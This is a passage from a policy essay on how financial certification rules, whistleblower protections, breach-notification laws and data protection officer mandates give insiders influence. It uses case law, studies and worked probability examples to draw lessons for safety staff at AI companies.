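Accounting has two features that make a signature meaningful. Accountants share detailed standards, so a controller can say which rule the $40 million breaks. An auditor can also expose a false figure later by discovering that the customers never placed the orders. A statement that an AI model is safe to release often has neither feature. Experts disagree about which tests matter and what result is good enough, and what happens after the release may not show who was right.

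Suppose a head of safety certifies that each new model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, there is about a 98 percent chance that 20 releases in a row will cause no disaster. If the risk is actually 1 in 100, the chance is still about 82 percent. Years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the certifications were accurate. A disaster would raise suspicion, but the signer could reply that even a 1 in 1,000 event sometimes happens, and it would be hard to prove that they knew the risk was higher.

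A law that required executives to certify only that a model is "safe" would probably produce confident signatures and very few penalties. Section 302's duty to tell the auditors and the audit committee about known weaknesses is more useful to copy. An AI company's chief executive could certify that the company ran the tests it describes, that it tested the version it is about to release, and that the board has seen every serious unexplained result and every unresolved objection from the safety team. An investigator could check these statements against test logs and emails, even if no one agreed on how dangerous the model was.

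A law could also require sub-certifications instead of leaving them to the company. In the Monday launch example, the engineer who ran the tests would be asked to certify that there were no unexplained results, and would have to refuse because there was one. The chief executive would then have to show the odd result to the board before signing. The launch might still go ahead, but the directors would have decided knowing about the result. The engineer would need the same protection from dismissal and replacement as a safety officer with a veto.

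Companies could still respond as they may have after 2002, by changing what they do instead of what they report. A company that has to disclose every worrying result has a reason to run fewer tests, and its certification would still be accurate. A direct mandate to run a minimum list of tests would make this harder. The engineers would then have results to report, and could refuse to sign if the company had skipped a test.

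## Do whistleblower protections protect people and change companies?

An engineer who refuses to certify a test report may lose their job, and so may an accountant who questions the figures. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore covered whistleblowers as well as the signing of financial reports, and the Dodd-Frank Act added to whistleblowers' rights eight years later. Only some of these provisions protect anyone, though people tend to call them all whistleblower protection.

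Under Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company may not retaliate against employees by dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening or harassing them for reporting what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders or a breach of the SEC's rules. Section 301 requires the board's audit committee to have a procedure for receiving complaints about the company's accounts, and employees must be able to use it anonymously. Many companies meet this requirement by hiring an outside firm to run a hotline. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a person whose tip leads the SEC to impose penalties of more than $1 million can claim between 10 and 30 percent of what the agency collects.

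If similar rules covered the Monday launch, the engineer could report the odd result through the internal channel. The ban on retaliation would matter once the company had punished the engineer for using that channel. The engineer could earn a reward only by telling the regulator, and it would arrive years later, if at all. Rodrigues (2022) describes the choice between rewards and protection as "carrots or shields", though a legislature can provide both.

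### How an employee proves retaliation

Sarbanes-Oxley gives an employee 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a part of the Labor Department that also investigates retaliation under two dozen other laws. If the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can take the case to federal court.

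JD Supra explains that the employee must show that the report "was a contributing factor" in the punishment. The employer then loses unless it can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This standard of proof is higher than usual in civil cases, so the rule as written favours the employee.

Trevor Murray has spent more than a decade in litigation over the meaning of "contributing factor". He wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for clients of the Swiss bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports gave his independent views. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant them. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, a few months after a strong performance review, and said it was cutting costs. A jury believed Murray and awarded him $903,300, and the court added about $1.77 million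 for his legal costs, according to Miller Nash's *We Can't Have No Retaliation Part One*.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict in 2022 because the trial judge hadn't told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in February 2024 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*). An employer therefore breaks the law if it fires someone for making a report, even if it bears them no ill will and believes they would be happier elsewhere.

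The case then went back to the Second Circuit, where UBS now objected that the judge had told jurors a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. In February 2025 the court threw out the verdict again. It reasoned that jurors could have found for Murray because whistleblowing tends to get people dismissed, without deciding that it had helped get him dismissed. The court wrote that Murray's report must "actually cause or help cause the termination decision" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

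Murray asked the Supreme Court to intervene again because, by his count, eight other appeals courts used the looser definition. UBS (2025) replied that the Court had already described a contributing factor as one with "a share in bringing about" the punishment. The Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog, so the stricter definition now applies to Wall Street. Murray had a good review, a clear complaint and a jury verdict in his favor, which is more than most whistleblowers have, but he would still need a new trial to recover anything.

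### Few whistleblowers win outright

*Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) studied the Labor Department's decisions during the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley protections. Employees filed 491 complaints. OSHA resolved 361 of them and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6 percent.

Moberly blamed much of this on legal technicalities. He testified to a House subcommittee that the administrative law judges who hear appeals from OSHA's findings had ruled that more than 95 percent of cases failed at least one legal test (testimony reproduced in Fulcrum Inquiry, 2008). These tests included whether the employee had reported the right type of misconduct to the right person, and whether they had filed within the 90-day limit, which Congress doubled in 2010. A judge can dismiss a claim that fails such a test without deciding whether the company retaliated.

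Outright wins have since become even rarer. The table adds up OSHA's yearly figures for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints from fiscal 2018 to 2023.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 1.1% |
| Settlement | 156 | 19.4% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 | 58.0% |
| Employee took the case to federal court | 89 | 11.1% |
| Employee withdrew the complaint | 83 | 10.3% |

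About one employee in five therefore got something, nearly always through a settlement. Across all the laws that OSHA enforces, the share was about one in four. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 21 percent of complaints ended well for the whistleblower in 2007. But the figures don't distinguish large settlements from small ones that companies paid to end a nuisance. They also don't show what happened to the 89 employees who went to court.

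OSHA now has fewer people to investigate more whistleblower complaints. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey reports in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, when the agency opened 3,352 cases. That is about 29 new cases for each employee, up from 22 in 2023. The U.S. government's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would move most of this work and 38 of the 114 staff to a new Office of Civil Rights.

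### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

Employees are an important source of information about fraud, but many cases come to light in other ways. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the 216 cases examined in depth, employees exposed 17 percent and the media 13 percent, according to Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In about 30 percent of cases, the company's own management or board revealed the fraud.

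In 82 percent of cases in which the employee's name became public, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities. Many said they wouldn't blow the whistle again. The figure is based on the employees' own accounts and leaves out those who stayed anonymous, often to avoid such treatment. Most of the frauds also began before the Sarbanes-Oxley protections existed. But the named cases are the ones a colleague will have heard about when deciding whether to speak up.

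Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. The False Claims Act, a US federal law, lets people who sue companies for defrauding the government keep a share of what the government recovers. Health care companies bill the government heavily, so their employees can often use the law. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. Other differences between industries could also explain this gap. For example, a nurse or billing clerk may be able to recognise a false bill more easily than an employee of a software company can recognise fraud there.

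### Do companies behave better?

The best evidence that protection changes what companies do comes from workplace accidents. Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason or none. In 1959, state courts began to make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy, such as firing someone for refusing to lie under oath. They extended it in 1973 to workers who claim compensation for injuries and in 1981 to whistleblowers. Fifteen states had adopted the exception by 1980 and 42 by 1990.

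In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) compared changes in injury rates in states that had adopted the exception with changes in states that hadn't yet. They counted serious injuries using the inspections that OSHA must make when a worker dies or an accident puts at least three in hospital. The exception reduced the injury rate by about 13 percent, and separate records of workplace deaths gave almost the same result.

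The national rate of fatal injuries fell from 7.5 to 4.4 per 100,000 workers between 1980 and 1994, while the share of employees in states with the exception rose by 45 percentage points. Johnson and his co-authors therefore credit the exception with about 14 percent of the fall:

12.4% fewer deaths × 0.45 ÷ 41% overall decline ≈ 13.6%.

The result is fairly convincing because the timing of adoption depended partly on chance, since a court can adopt the exception only when a suitable case comes before it, and because injury rates in the adopting states hadn't already been falling faster than elsewhere. Employers also complied better with safety regulations after a state adopted the exception. Outside construction, the total severity of violations was 13.5 percent lower in inspections that OSHA had scheduled without regard to a workplace's record.

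Statutes reduced injuries less than court decisions did. Statutes that protected whistleblowers were associated with 8 percent fewer injuries in the simplest comparison, but this result was less stable. Those that protected only compensation claims had no measurable effect. Johnson and his colleagues attribute the difference between statutes and court decisions to the size of the penalty. Employees could sue for punitive damages under the court-made exception, but few of the statutes allowed this. The statutes that did allow it reduced injuries more than the rest.

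This is hard to apply to whistleblowers, mainly because the exception also protected injured workers who claimed compensation. Such claims raise an employer's insurance premiums, which gives the employer a reason to prevent accidents even if nobody reports a hazard. The benefit was also concentrated in workplaces with a union, where injuries fell by about 20 percent. In the most detailed comparison, injuries hardly changed elsewhere. Unions tell workers about their rights and help them file claims, but few bankers or software engineers have one.

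Accounting studies look at listed companies, where the harm falls on investors. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) examined 317 large companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010. These companies reported their finances more honestly and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies for at least two years after the year of the complaint.

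Before the complaint, these companies had also been significantly more likely than others to misreport, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. That suggests the whistleblowers were often right, but it also makes it harder to tell whether their complaints caused the later improvement. A company with unusually bad accounts one year is likely to have better ones later, whether or not anyone complains. New managers or an alert auditor might also have cleaned up the accounts around then. The comparison with similar companies reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

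Rewards are harder to study because Dodd-Frank introduced them for all listed companies at once. However, some states already rewarded people who reported accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested, so Dodd-Frank changed little for those companies. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used them as a control group for companies whose employees could now claim a reward for the first time, and concluded that the new rewards led managers to prevent and avoid fraud. In an earlier dissertation, Lee estimated that exposure to one of the state laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent.

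Nobody can count frauds that remain hidden, so studies like these estimate the probability of fraud from patterns in a company's accounts. Managers who fear a tip may stop committing fraud, or they may commit it in ways that leave fewer such patterns. The companies that state pension funds choose to invest in may also differ from others in ways that affected how those companies responded to Dodd-Frank.

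*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) studied how larger rewards affect whistleblowing. It compared regions where federal appeals court decisions had made it more profitable to sue under the False Claims Act with regions where they hadn't. Where the incentives had increased, employees filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share. That share should have fallen if the extra lawsuits had been mostly opportunistic. The study is good evidence that people respond to money, but more lawsuits don't necessarily mean that companies cheat less. The cases also concern false claims for government money, where rewards can be paid out of the money recovered.

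Section 301 requires all listed companies to have an internal reporting channel, so we would now learn little by comparing companies with and without one. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) instead studied how much employees use these channels, with data on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed companies. Companies where use was one standard deviation higher faced about 7 percent fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 percent less to settle them.

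A busy hotline may simply be a sign of a well-run company, where employees expect managers to listen and which would attract fewer lawsuits anyway. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* notes that the data came from NAVEX Global, which sells these systems. A law that requires a hotline also can't make employees trust it. Stubben and Welch measured how actively a company used its system partly by how often managers followed up on reports, and section 301 does nothing to ensure that they follow up well.

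### How a law can deter when few people win under it

Whistleblower laws can change how companies behave even though employees rarely win cases under them. This is partly because managers usually fear what will happen if the wrongdoing is revealed more than they fear the penalty for retaliation.

Suppose managers can save $10 million by hiding a defect, and would lose $100 million if it came out. Ten employees know about it. If each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

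1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the expected loss is about $5 million and hiding the defect pays. If legal protection raises each employee's chance of reporting to 1.5 percent, the chance that somebody talks rises to 14 percent. The expected loss is now $14 million, and managers who care only about money will fix the defect. Each employee is still very unlikely to report it, and one who did might well lose a retaliation case afterwards.

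A losing complaint can also hurt the company. OSHA sends the SEC a copy of every Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so the securities regulator learns of the alleged fraud even if OSHA later dismisses the case because the employee filed late. Wilde explained his results this way in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, saying that a complaint "puts management on notice" that regulators may look more closely. Managers have reason to worry, because *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that penalties were higher in cases that involved a whistleblower. That may be partly because whistleblowers come forward more often in the worst cases.

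Win rates are also a poor measure of how well the law works, because they count only the cases that reach a decision. If companies stop dismissing whistleblowers when the retaliation would be obvious, and settle the strong claims that remain, investigators will mostly decide weak or ambiguous ones. The win rate could be zero under a ban on retaliation that worked perfectly, or under one that nobody took seriously, like the rights of German environmental officers that almost never came before a court.

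Some of the deterrence may depend on people overestimating the law's protection. Ali (2026), in *Filling in the Gap*, notes that many American workers think they have more protection from dismissal than they do, which would make them more willing to speak up. Managers may also overestimate the legal risk of firing someone. Johnson and his colleagues cite a 1992 article by Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger on "the inflated threat of wrongful discharge". If both sides overestimate the protection, companies will behave better than the real odds would justify, but whistleblowers will risk their jobs for protection they may not have.

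This explanation has limits. The accident study found that small penalties for retaliation had little effect, and section 806 provides reinstatement, back pay and compensation for other losses such as legal fees, but not punitive damages. A company that expects to gain a lot by silencing someone can accept those as a business expense if the dismissal frightens the other nine employees enough. In the example, hiding the next defect becomes profitable again if each remaining employee's chance of reporting falls back to 0.5 percent.

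### Do rewards bypass the company, and does protection shelter poor employees?

Companies have long objected that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the regulator. A company can fix a problem within days of an internal report, whereas an SEC investigation takes years. Rewards might also encourage someone to wait while a fraud grows, since the payment is a share of the penalty.

Most of the employees whom the SEC has rewarded raised the matter inside the company first, according to the agency's annual reports. Its rules encourage this, because someone who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days keeps their place in the queue for a reward. But only a small minority of the people who send tips win rewards, and the others may have behaved differently. Stubben and Welch found fewer reports to regulators at companies with active internal reporting systems, according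 to JD Supra's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Reporting System*, part of a series that NAVEX sponsored. That could mean that the companies solved the problems themselves, or that they were good at keeping them from regulators.

A Supreme Court decision probably does more than the money to push employees to report outside the company. Dodd-Frank has its own ban on retaliation, with double back pay and direct access to federal court. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Court held that this ban protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only the audit committee has only the weaker protection of section 806. A lawyer who wanted to keep a client safe would advise reporting to the SEC as well, even if the company seemed willing to fix the problem.

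Rewards may matter less in future if the SEC pays fewer of them. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, less than the year before, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026). The agency's staff shrank by 17 percent during the year. The average award was more than $1.25 million, but the SEC receives thousands of tips a year and few lead to a payment. For someone with a well-paid career to lose, the expected reward may be smaller than the expected loss.

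Another worry is that an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work will file a complaint first and then call the dismissal retaliation. The law partly addresses this by letting the employer prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Conn Maciel Carey advises employers to document such decisions carefully. Good records let a manager dismiss a poor performer who has complained, but a manager could also build up a record over time to justify dismissing a good employee.

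If protection sheltered many poor performers, it should have made companies less productive. Johnson and his colleagues cite earlier research which found that the court-made exception had no effect on productivity or employment. An early version of the study by Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped detect it without increasing frivolous suits. Moberly's findings suggest that many of the complaints OSHA dismissed failed for reasons unconnected with the employee's work or honesty, so its high dismissal rate is not necessarily evidence of opportunism. Some people surely abuse the rules, but none of this evidence suggests that enough do so to outweigh the benefits.

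### Dangers that break no law

Catherine Coward, a nurse in Georgia, was on duty in a psychiatric ward when a patient attempted suicide. When managers asked the staff what had gone wrong, Coward told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made the attempt possible, and the hospital, MCG Health, fired her. She lost her whistleblower claim because no Georgia law made understaffing illegal, and the court treated it as a matter of "internal policy".

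Ali uses Coward's case to describe the gap in the law that matters most for new technology. An employee who discovers a serious danger before any legislators know about it may have no protection. Federal laws protect private employees only if they report particular kinds of offence. State laws vary, but most protect employees only if they report something that is illegal or that they reasonably believe is illegal. California's general statute has this limit, although a separate one protects health workers who complain about patient safety.

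A few states go further. New York protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if it breaks no law. To be protected in Maine, an employee only has to report in good faith a condition or practice that puts someone's health or safety at risk. Colorado passed a law during the COVID-19 pandemic that covers dangers in the workplace, and the state's highest court hasn't yet decided how much further the law reaches.

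The court-made exception that reduced workplace accidents sometimes fills the gap, because public policy can include safety in general. In Ohio, two dental workers lost their jobs after warning their employer about a dentist who came to work hungover and had injured a patient. They couldn't use the state's whistleblower statute because the dentist had committed no crime, but a court let them go ahead with a claim under the exception. Georgia doesn't recognise the exception, so Coward couldn't do the same.

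Other courts have read it very narrowly. Todd Jarrell, a cable technician in West Virginia, reported that colleagues were sabotaging phone lines to earn overtime for repairing them. He alleged that someone had died in a medical emergency because the lines were down. Sabotaging phone lines is a crime in West Virginia, but the state's highest court ruled against him in 2023, reasoning that the statute concerned a "property crime" and didn't announce a public policy. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law therefore has little reason to be confident of protection.

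Judges have some reason for caution. If anything harmful could count as a breach of public policy, employers wouldn't know in advance which dismissals were illegal, and courts would be making rules that legislatures had declined to make. Ali would limit the problem by protecting only health and safety complaints that employees make inside the company, so the employer hears about the danger first and has a chance to deal with it. The proposal builds on a 1996 decision in which Washington's supreme court protected an armoured-truck guard who broke company rules by leaving his truck to help a woman being chased by a man with a knife.

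Such a rule would help the engineer in the Monday launch example, because reporting the odd result to the board would be an internal complaint about safety. New York's law might not protect the engineer, because the company could argue that a result the engineer can't yet explain is not a "specific" danger. The newer a technology is, the more often its early warnings will be hard to explain. Several recent AI statutes protect certain employees who report serious dangers, and their value depends heavily on how they define those dangers.

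Direct mandates can close part of the gap. California sets minimum ratios of nurses to patients, so a nurse there who reports a ward below the minimum is reporting a breach of the law and can claim protection under the general statute. A mandate also gives the regulator something to enforce. Without one, there is no fine, so a whistleblower promised 30 percent of it would receive nothing.

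## When do laws give security and privacy officers more say?

A rule can help insiders without mentioning them, as California's nurse-to-patient ratios do. Security officers also gained influence this way, from breach-notification laws, which make a company tell people when someone has obtained sensitive data about them, such as their Social Security numbers. California passed the first in 2002 and didn't require companies to employ a security officer or listen to one. Every other state eventually passed a breach-notification law too.

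### Having to tell the customers

Before these laws, a company could often keep a breach secret, so a security officer who asked for better protection was warning management about a loss that would fall mostly on customers. Once the company had to announce the breach, it also had to pay for notification letters and faced bad press. In the earlier inequality, the laws raised q, the chance that ignoring a warning hurts the company.

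In 2007 the Samuelson Clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, published interviews with security chiefs from various industries. There were only seven interviews. They covered how companies decide what to spend on security, according to TRUST's *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007), a notice from a research centre that helped fund the study. Schneier's *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (2007) quotes a summary in which the officers said that the duty to give notice of breaches had "empowered" them to introduce access controls, auditing and encryption, and had made people at every level of the business more aware of security. Some officers sent their staff news reports of breaches at other companies, with lessons for their own.

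Pat Cahalan, a reader of Schneier's blog, explained why such reports help. Managers may ignore a warning that their systems are insecure, but they pay more attention if they hear that a company in the news did things the same way.

*The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) draws on longer interviews, held in 2008 and 2009, with the security chiefs of nine large organisations, from a computer manufacturer to a health insurer. Five of the nine said, without being asked specifically about breach laws, that these laws had substantially influenced what they did. One health care organisation had encrypted 40,000 laptops in a very short time. Encryption was attractive because most of the laws don't require notice if the stolen data was encrypted.

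But a security chief in health care complained that breach laws had "reversed the whole direction security was taking". The security team had been building the skills and tools to resist increasingly sophisticated attacks on its network. After the laws, the money went to encryption, with little thought about whether anyone used the data. Thaw concluded that breach laws made companies rely less on their security professionals' judgement, since a manager can find out whether a laptop is encrypted without asking an expert.

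The two sets of interviews are compatible if the laws helped officers get some things and not others. Officers who wanted to encrypt data could now show management exactly which penalty encryption would avoid, while those more worried about intruders in the network had no such argument and had to compete with the encryption project for money. Similarly, a law that made AI companies announce only thefts of their models might get the security team a larger budget without getting the safety team its four weeks.

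These are also the officers' own accounts, and they came from large organisations. Winn (2009) argued in *Are "Better" Security Breach Notification Laws Possible?* that the laws gave most businesses only weak incentives, partly because customers who receive a notice have no general right to compensation. Winn cites a survey of 60 American organisations in which only 7 percent had encrypted sensitive data from end to end and 47 percent hadn't finished encrypting their laptops. Winn also cites a 2008 Carnegie Mellon study that found almost no effect on identity theft. The version of that study published in 2011 estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent.

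Thaw tried to measure the effect on breaches themselves, using incidents reported between 2000 and 2010. Federal rules already required health and financial companies to write their own security plans, a form of management-based regulation, while other companies had only the breach laws. Once companies were fully reporting their breaches, the number fell almost four times as fast at the companies with only breach laws. Thaw took this as a sign that health and financial companies had less room to improve, and concluded that the two kinds of rule together might be up to four times as effective as breach laws alone. The slower decline is weak evidence for this, because it could also mean that health and financial companies responded less to the new laws. Thaw acknowledges that the study had no control group and that the ratio changes with the dates chosen.

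### Does a vague law help?

American privacy officers seem to have gained influence from a much less specific law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and for years it used this power to police privacy without a general privacy statute. Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders in the field. The officers' companies had begun to ask whether a use of data would violate customers' expectations, as well as whether customers had clicked to consent. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed the change to the FTC, privacy advocates, the media and the growth of the privacy profession.

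*Privacy in Europe* (2013) added breach laws to the list and described American companies as committing "relatively massive" resources to privacy even without any change in formal statutes.

Vague laws give privacy officers more say than detailed rules do, probably because a company can give a checklist to a junior lawyer but needs an expert to predict what a regulator will consider unfair next year. Executives therefore have to ask the privacy officer before they launch a product. This works only if executives expect the regulator to act and the public to find out, because otherwise they can interpret a vague duty to suit themselves.

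Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) found a similar pattern in Europe. Privacy practices were strongest in the United States and Germany, where the rules were vaguer, while companies in France and Spain concentrated on compliance. German law had required many companies to appoint a data protection officer since the 1970s, so a legally required post can have real influence. But the five countries studied differ in too many other ways to show that vaguer rules caused the stronger practices.

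For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed the engineers and lawyers who build products and write privacy notices. Few of the engineers remembered ever meeting one-on-one with a privacy professional to discuss their work, and many thought privacy meant encryption or giving users notice. Waldman concluded that the privacy officers' vision was "not yet fully realized" in the products. An officer can therefore have the chief executive's attention and still have little effect on what engineers build. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove, a privacy scholar, that they had also interviewed engineers, but at the same firms as the privacy officers. In the United States, they had chosen those officers because they were leaders, while Waldman's interviewees included people at start-ups. Waldman also found that companies were better at designing for privacy if a regulator had taken strong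 action against them.

Vague rules worked less well for security chiefs. The federal rules that Thaw studied called for "reasonable" security, and officers liked the freedom this gave them. But regulators mostly punished companies whose failures were obvious. A security chief who asked for a larger budget couldn't show that the law required it, because no regulator had punished a company with security as good as their own company's. Thaw suggested that regulators refer to technical standards that experts keep up to date, which would give officers something definite to cite without writing specific technologies into law.

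### Naming the officer in the law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a data protection officer at public bodies and at companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The organisation must involve the officer in all data protection issues in good time and give them the resources they need. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management.

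Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company's data protection officer can't stop a project. European regulators recommend that companies write down their reasons for rejecting the officer's advice, but the GDPR doesn't require it.

In 2023, 25 national regulators investigated how the rules on data protection officers were working. Most of the officers said they had the skills they needed, had clear tasks and could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). The regulators' joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), also reported in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) that some officers lacked resources, had conflicting duties or didn't report to top management, and that some organisations had never appointed the officer the law required. The officers' answers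 may be too favourable, because a regulator was asking and an officer who admitted to a lack of independence would have been reporting their employer for breaking the law.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists no changes to the position of data protection officers, but it lists changes to breach notification that could weaken them indirectly. Companies would have to tell the regulator only about breaches that are likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Officers would then find it harder to argue that the regulator will hear about a small failure.

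The proposal was still going through the EU's institutions in spring 2026, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* shows. Germany wanted to go further, and in the Council of the EU's *DE's comments on GDPR/P2B* (2026) it asked for a way to exclude small and medium-sized companies and low-risk uses of data from the GDPR. Companies outside the regulation would have no duty under it to appoint an officer.

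New York's 2017 rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies sets security requirements directly and also requires each company to have a chief information security officer, who must report to the board in writing at least once a year. Since amendments in 2023, the security officer and the highest-ranking executive must both sign an annual statement. They either certify that the company materially complied with the rule during the previous year or acknowledge that it didn't and list the requirements it missed. This makes it easier for the security officer to refuse to certify, because the officer can offer the chief executive an admission of noncompliance instead.

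The rule also requires companies to encrypt sensitive data. If a company finds this infeasible for stored data, it can use other protections, but only if the security officer has reviewed and approved them in writing. Because management needs this approval, the officer can influence the decision without starting a dispute, and can still allow an exception where encryption makes no sense.

Reports to the board are less dependable. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study, found that directors without cybersecurity expertise often ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?" Some boards rely on the security officer to teach them about cybersecurity and even how to oversee it. That gives the officer influence, but such directors are badly placed to notice when the officer has missed something or to back the officer in a technical dispute with the chief executive.

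There is some evidence that New York's rule works. *What Work?*, a Georgia Institute of Technology study comparing the effects of several regulations, concluded that such rules can meaningfully reduce breaches and singled out New York's. It also warned that the effect doesn't carry over to every setting. The New York rule contains many direct mandates, and these may explain the reduction better than the security officer does.

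### When the officer can be prosecuted

Joseph Sullivan was Uber's security chief in November 2016, when hackers told the company they had taken its data. The stolen records covered 57 million riders and drivers. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency about ten days before. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them falsely state in signed agreements that they had taken no data. Uber's next chief executive disclosed the breach a year later and fired Sullivan.

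In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. *Spurred By Data Breaches, CLOs Are Increasing Cybersecurity Leadership Role* (O'Malley, 2025) counts the conviction among the prominent federal cases against security chiefs. Prosecutors didn't charge Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time of the breach, despite evidence that he knew about the payment.

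Timothy Brown, the head of security at SolarWinds, was accused of fraud, not of hiding a breach from investigators. Many companies and government agencies use SolarWinds software to monitor their networks, and in 2020 about 18,000 customers installed updates containing a backdoor planted by hackers. The SEC sued Brown and the company in October 2023, claiming that they had told investors and customers that security was good while knowing it was poor. Some of its evidence came from Brown's own internal presentations, in one of which he had warned that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable.

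In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and its security chief but let a narrow set of fraud claims go ahead, as Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) explains. The surviving claims concerned a statement about security on the company's website. In July 2025 the parties told the court they had settled in principle. In November the SEC instead dropped the case for good, and the defendants gave up any related claims against the agency, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the decision was "in the exercise of its discretion". The case "established no rule of personal liability", according to *Data Governance for Generative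 and Agentic AI* (2026), so security chiefs still don't know how much they risk by staying at a company that overstates its security.

The Uber case gives officers a fairly clear reason to refuse. A security chief whose boss wants to hide a breach can reply that people get criminal records for that. The SolarWinds case is more troubling, because someone in Brown's position could have avoided the conflict between the public statement and the internal warnings either by insisting on correcting the statement or by no longer writing the warnings. The lawsuit alarmed "in-house gatekeepers", according to Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025). American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that some in the industry feared the lawsuit would discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses.

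An example shows when that fear makes sense. Suppose a security chief notices a serious weakness. If they write a memo about it and management does nothing, there is a 2 percent chance that they will later face charges, because the memo proves they knew. If they write nothing, the chance is 0.5 percent. If management fixes the problem, there is no risk. With s as the chance that the memo persuades management, writing it is the safer choice for the officer only if

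2% × (1 − s) < 0.5%,

which means s must be above 75 percent. Officers whom management usually ignores would do better to keep quiet, and theirs are the companies where a written warning matters most. But if the law treated the memo as a defence, and this cut the risk after an ignored warning to 0.2 percent, writing it would be safer however rarely management listened.

Liability is more likely to help if it applies to lying and concealment, and if officers who have warned the right people in writing are not liable. Executives who override a warning also have to be liable. Otherwise a chief executive can ignore the security chief's warning and leave the security chief to take the blame, which gives cautious people good reason to turn the job down.

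It is unclear whether security chiefs have become quieter or left their jobs. Many surveys on the subject come from companies that sell security products, and they measure whether officers are worried, which is a poor guide to what officers write down. There are signs that authority is moving to chief legal officers. O'Malley reports that a study by the Association of Corporate Counsel Foundation, the research arm of a body for company lawyers, found them increasingly taking the lead on cybersecurity. A legal chief may have more influence with the board than a security chief. But lawyers can claim that a risk assessment is confidential legal advice, which would make it harder for a regulator or a court to learn that anyone had warned the company.

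## What powers do AI laws give safety staff?

Most of the main AI laws in the United States and the European Union protect some employees who report dangers, but none gives an employee of an AI company the power to stop a release. Like breach-notification laws, they also make companies put certain things on record, which gives cautious staff something to cite.

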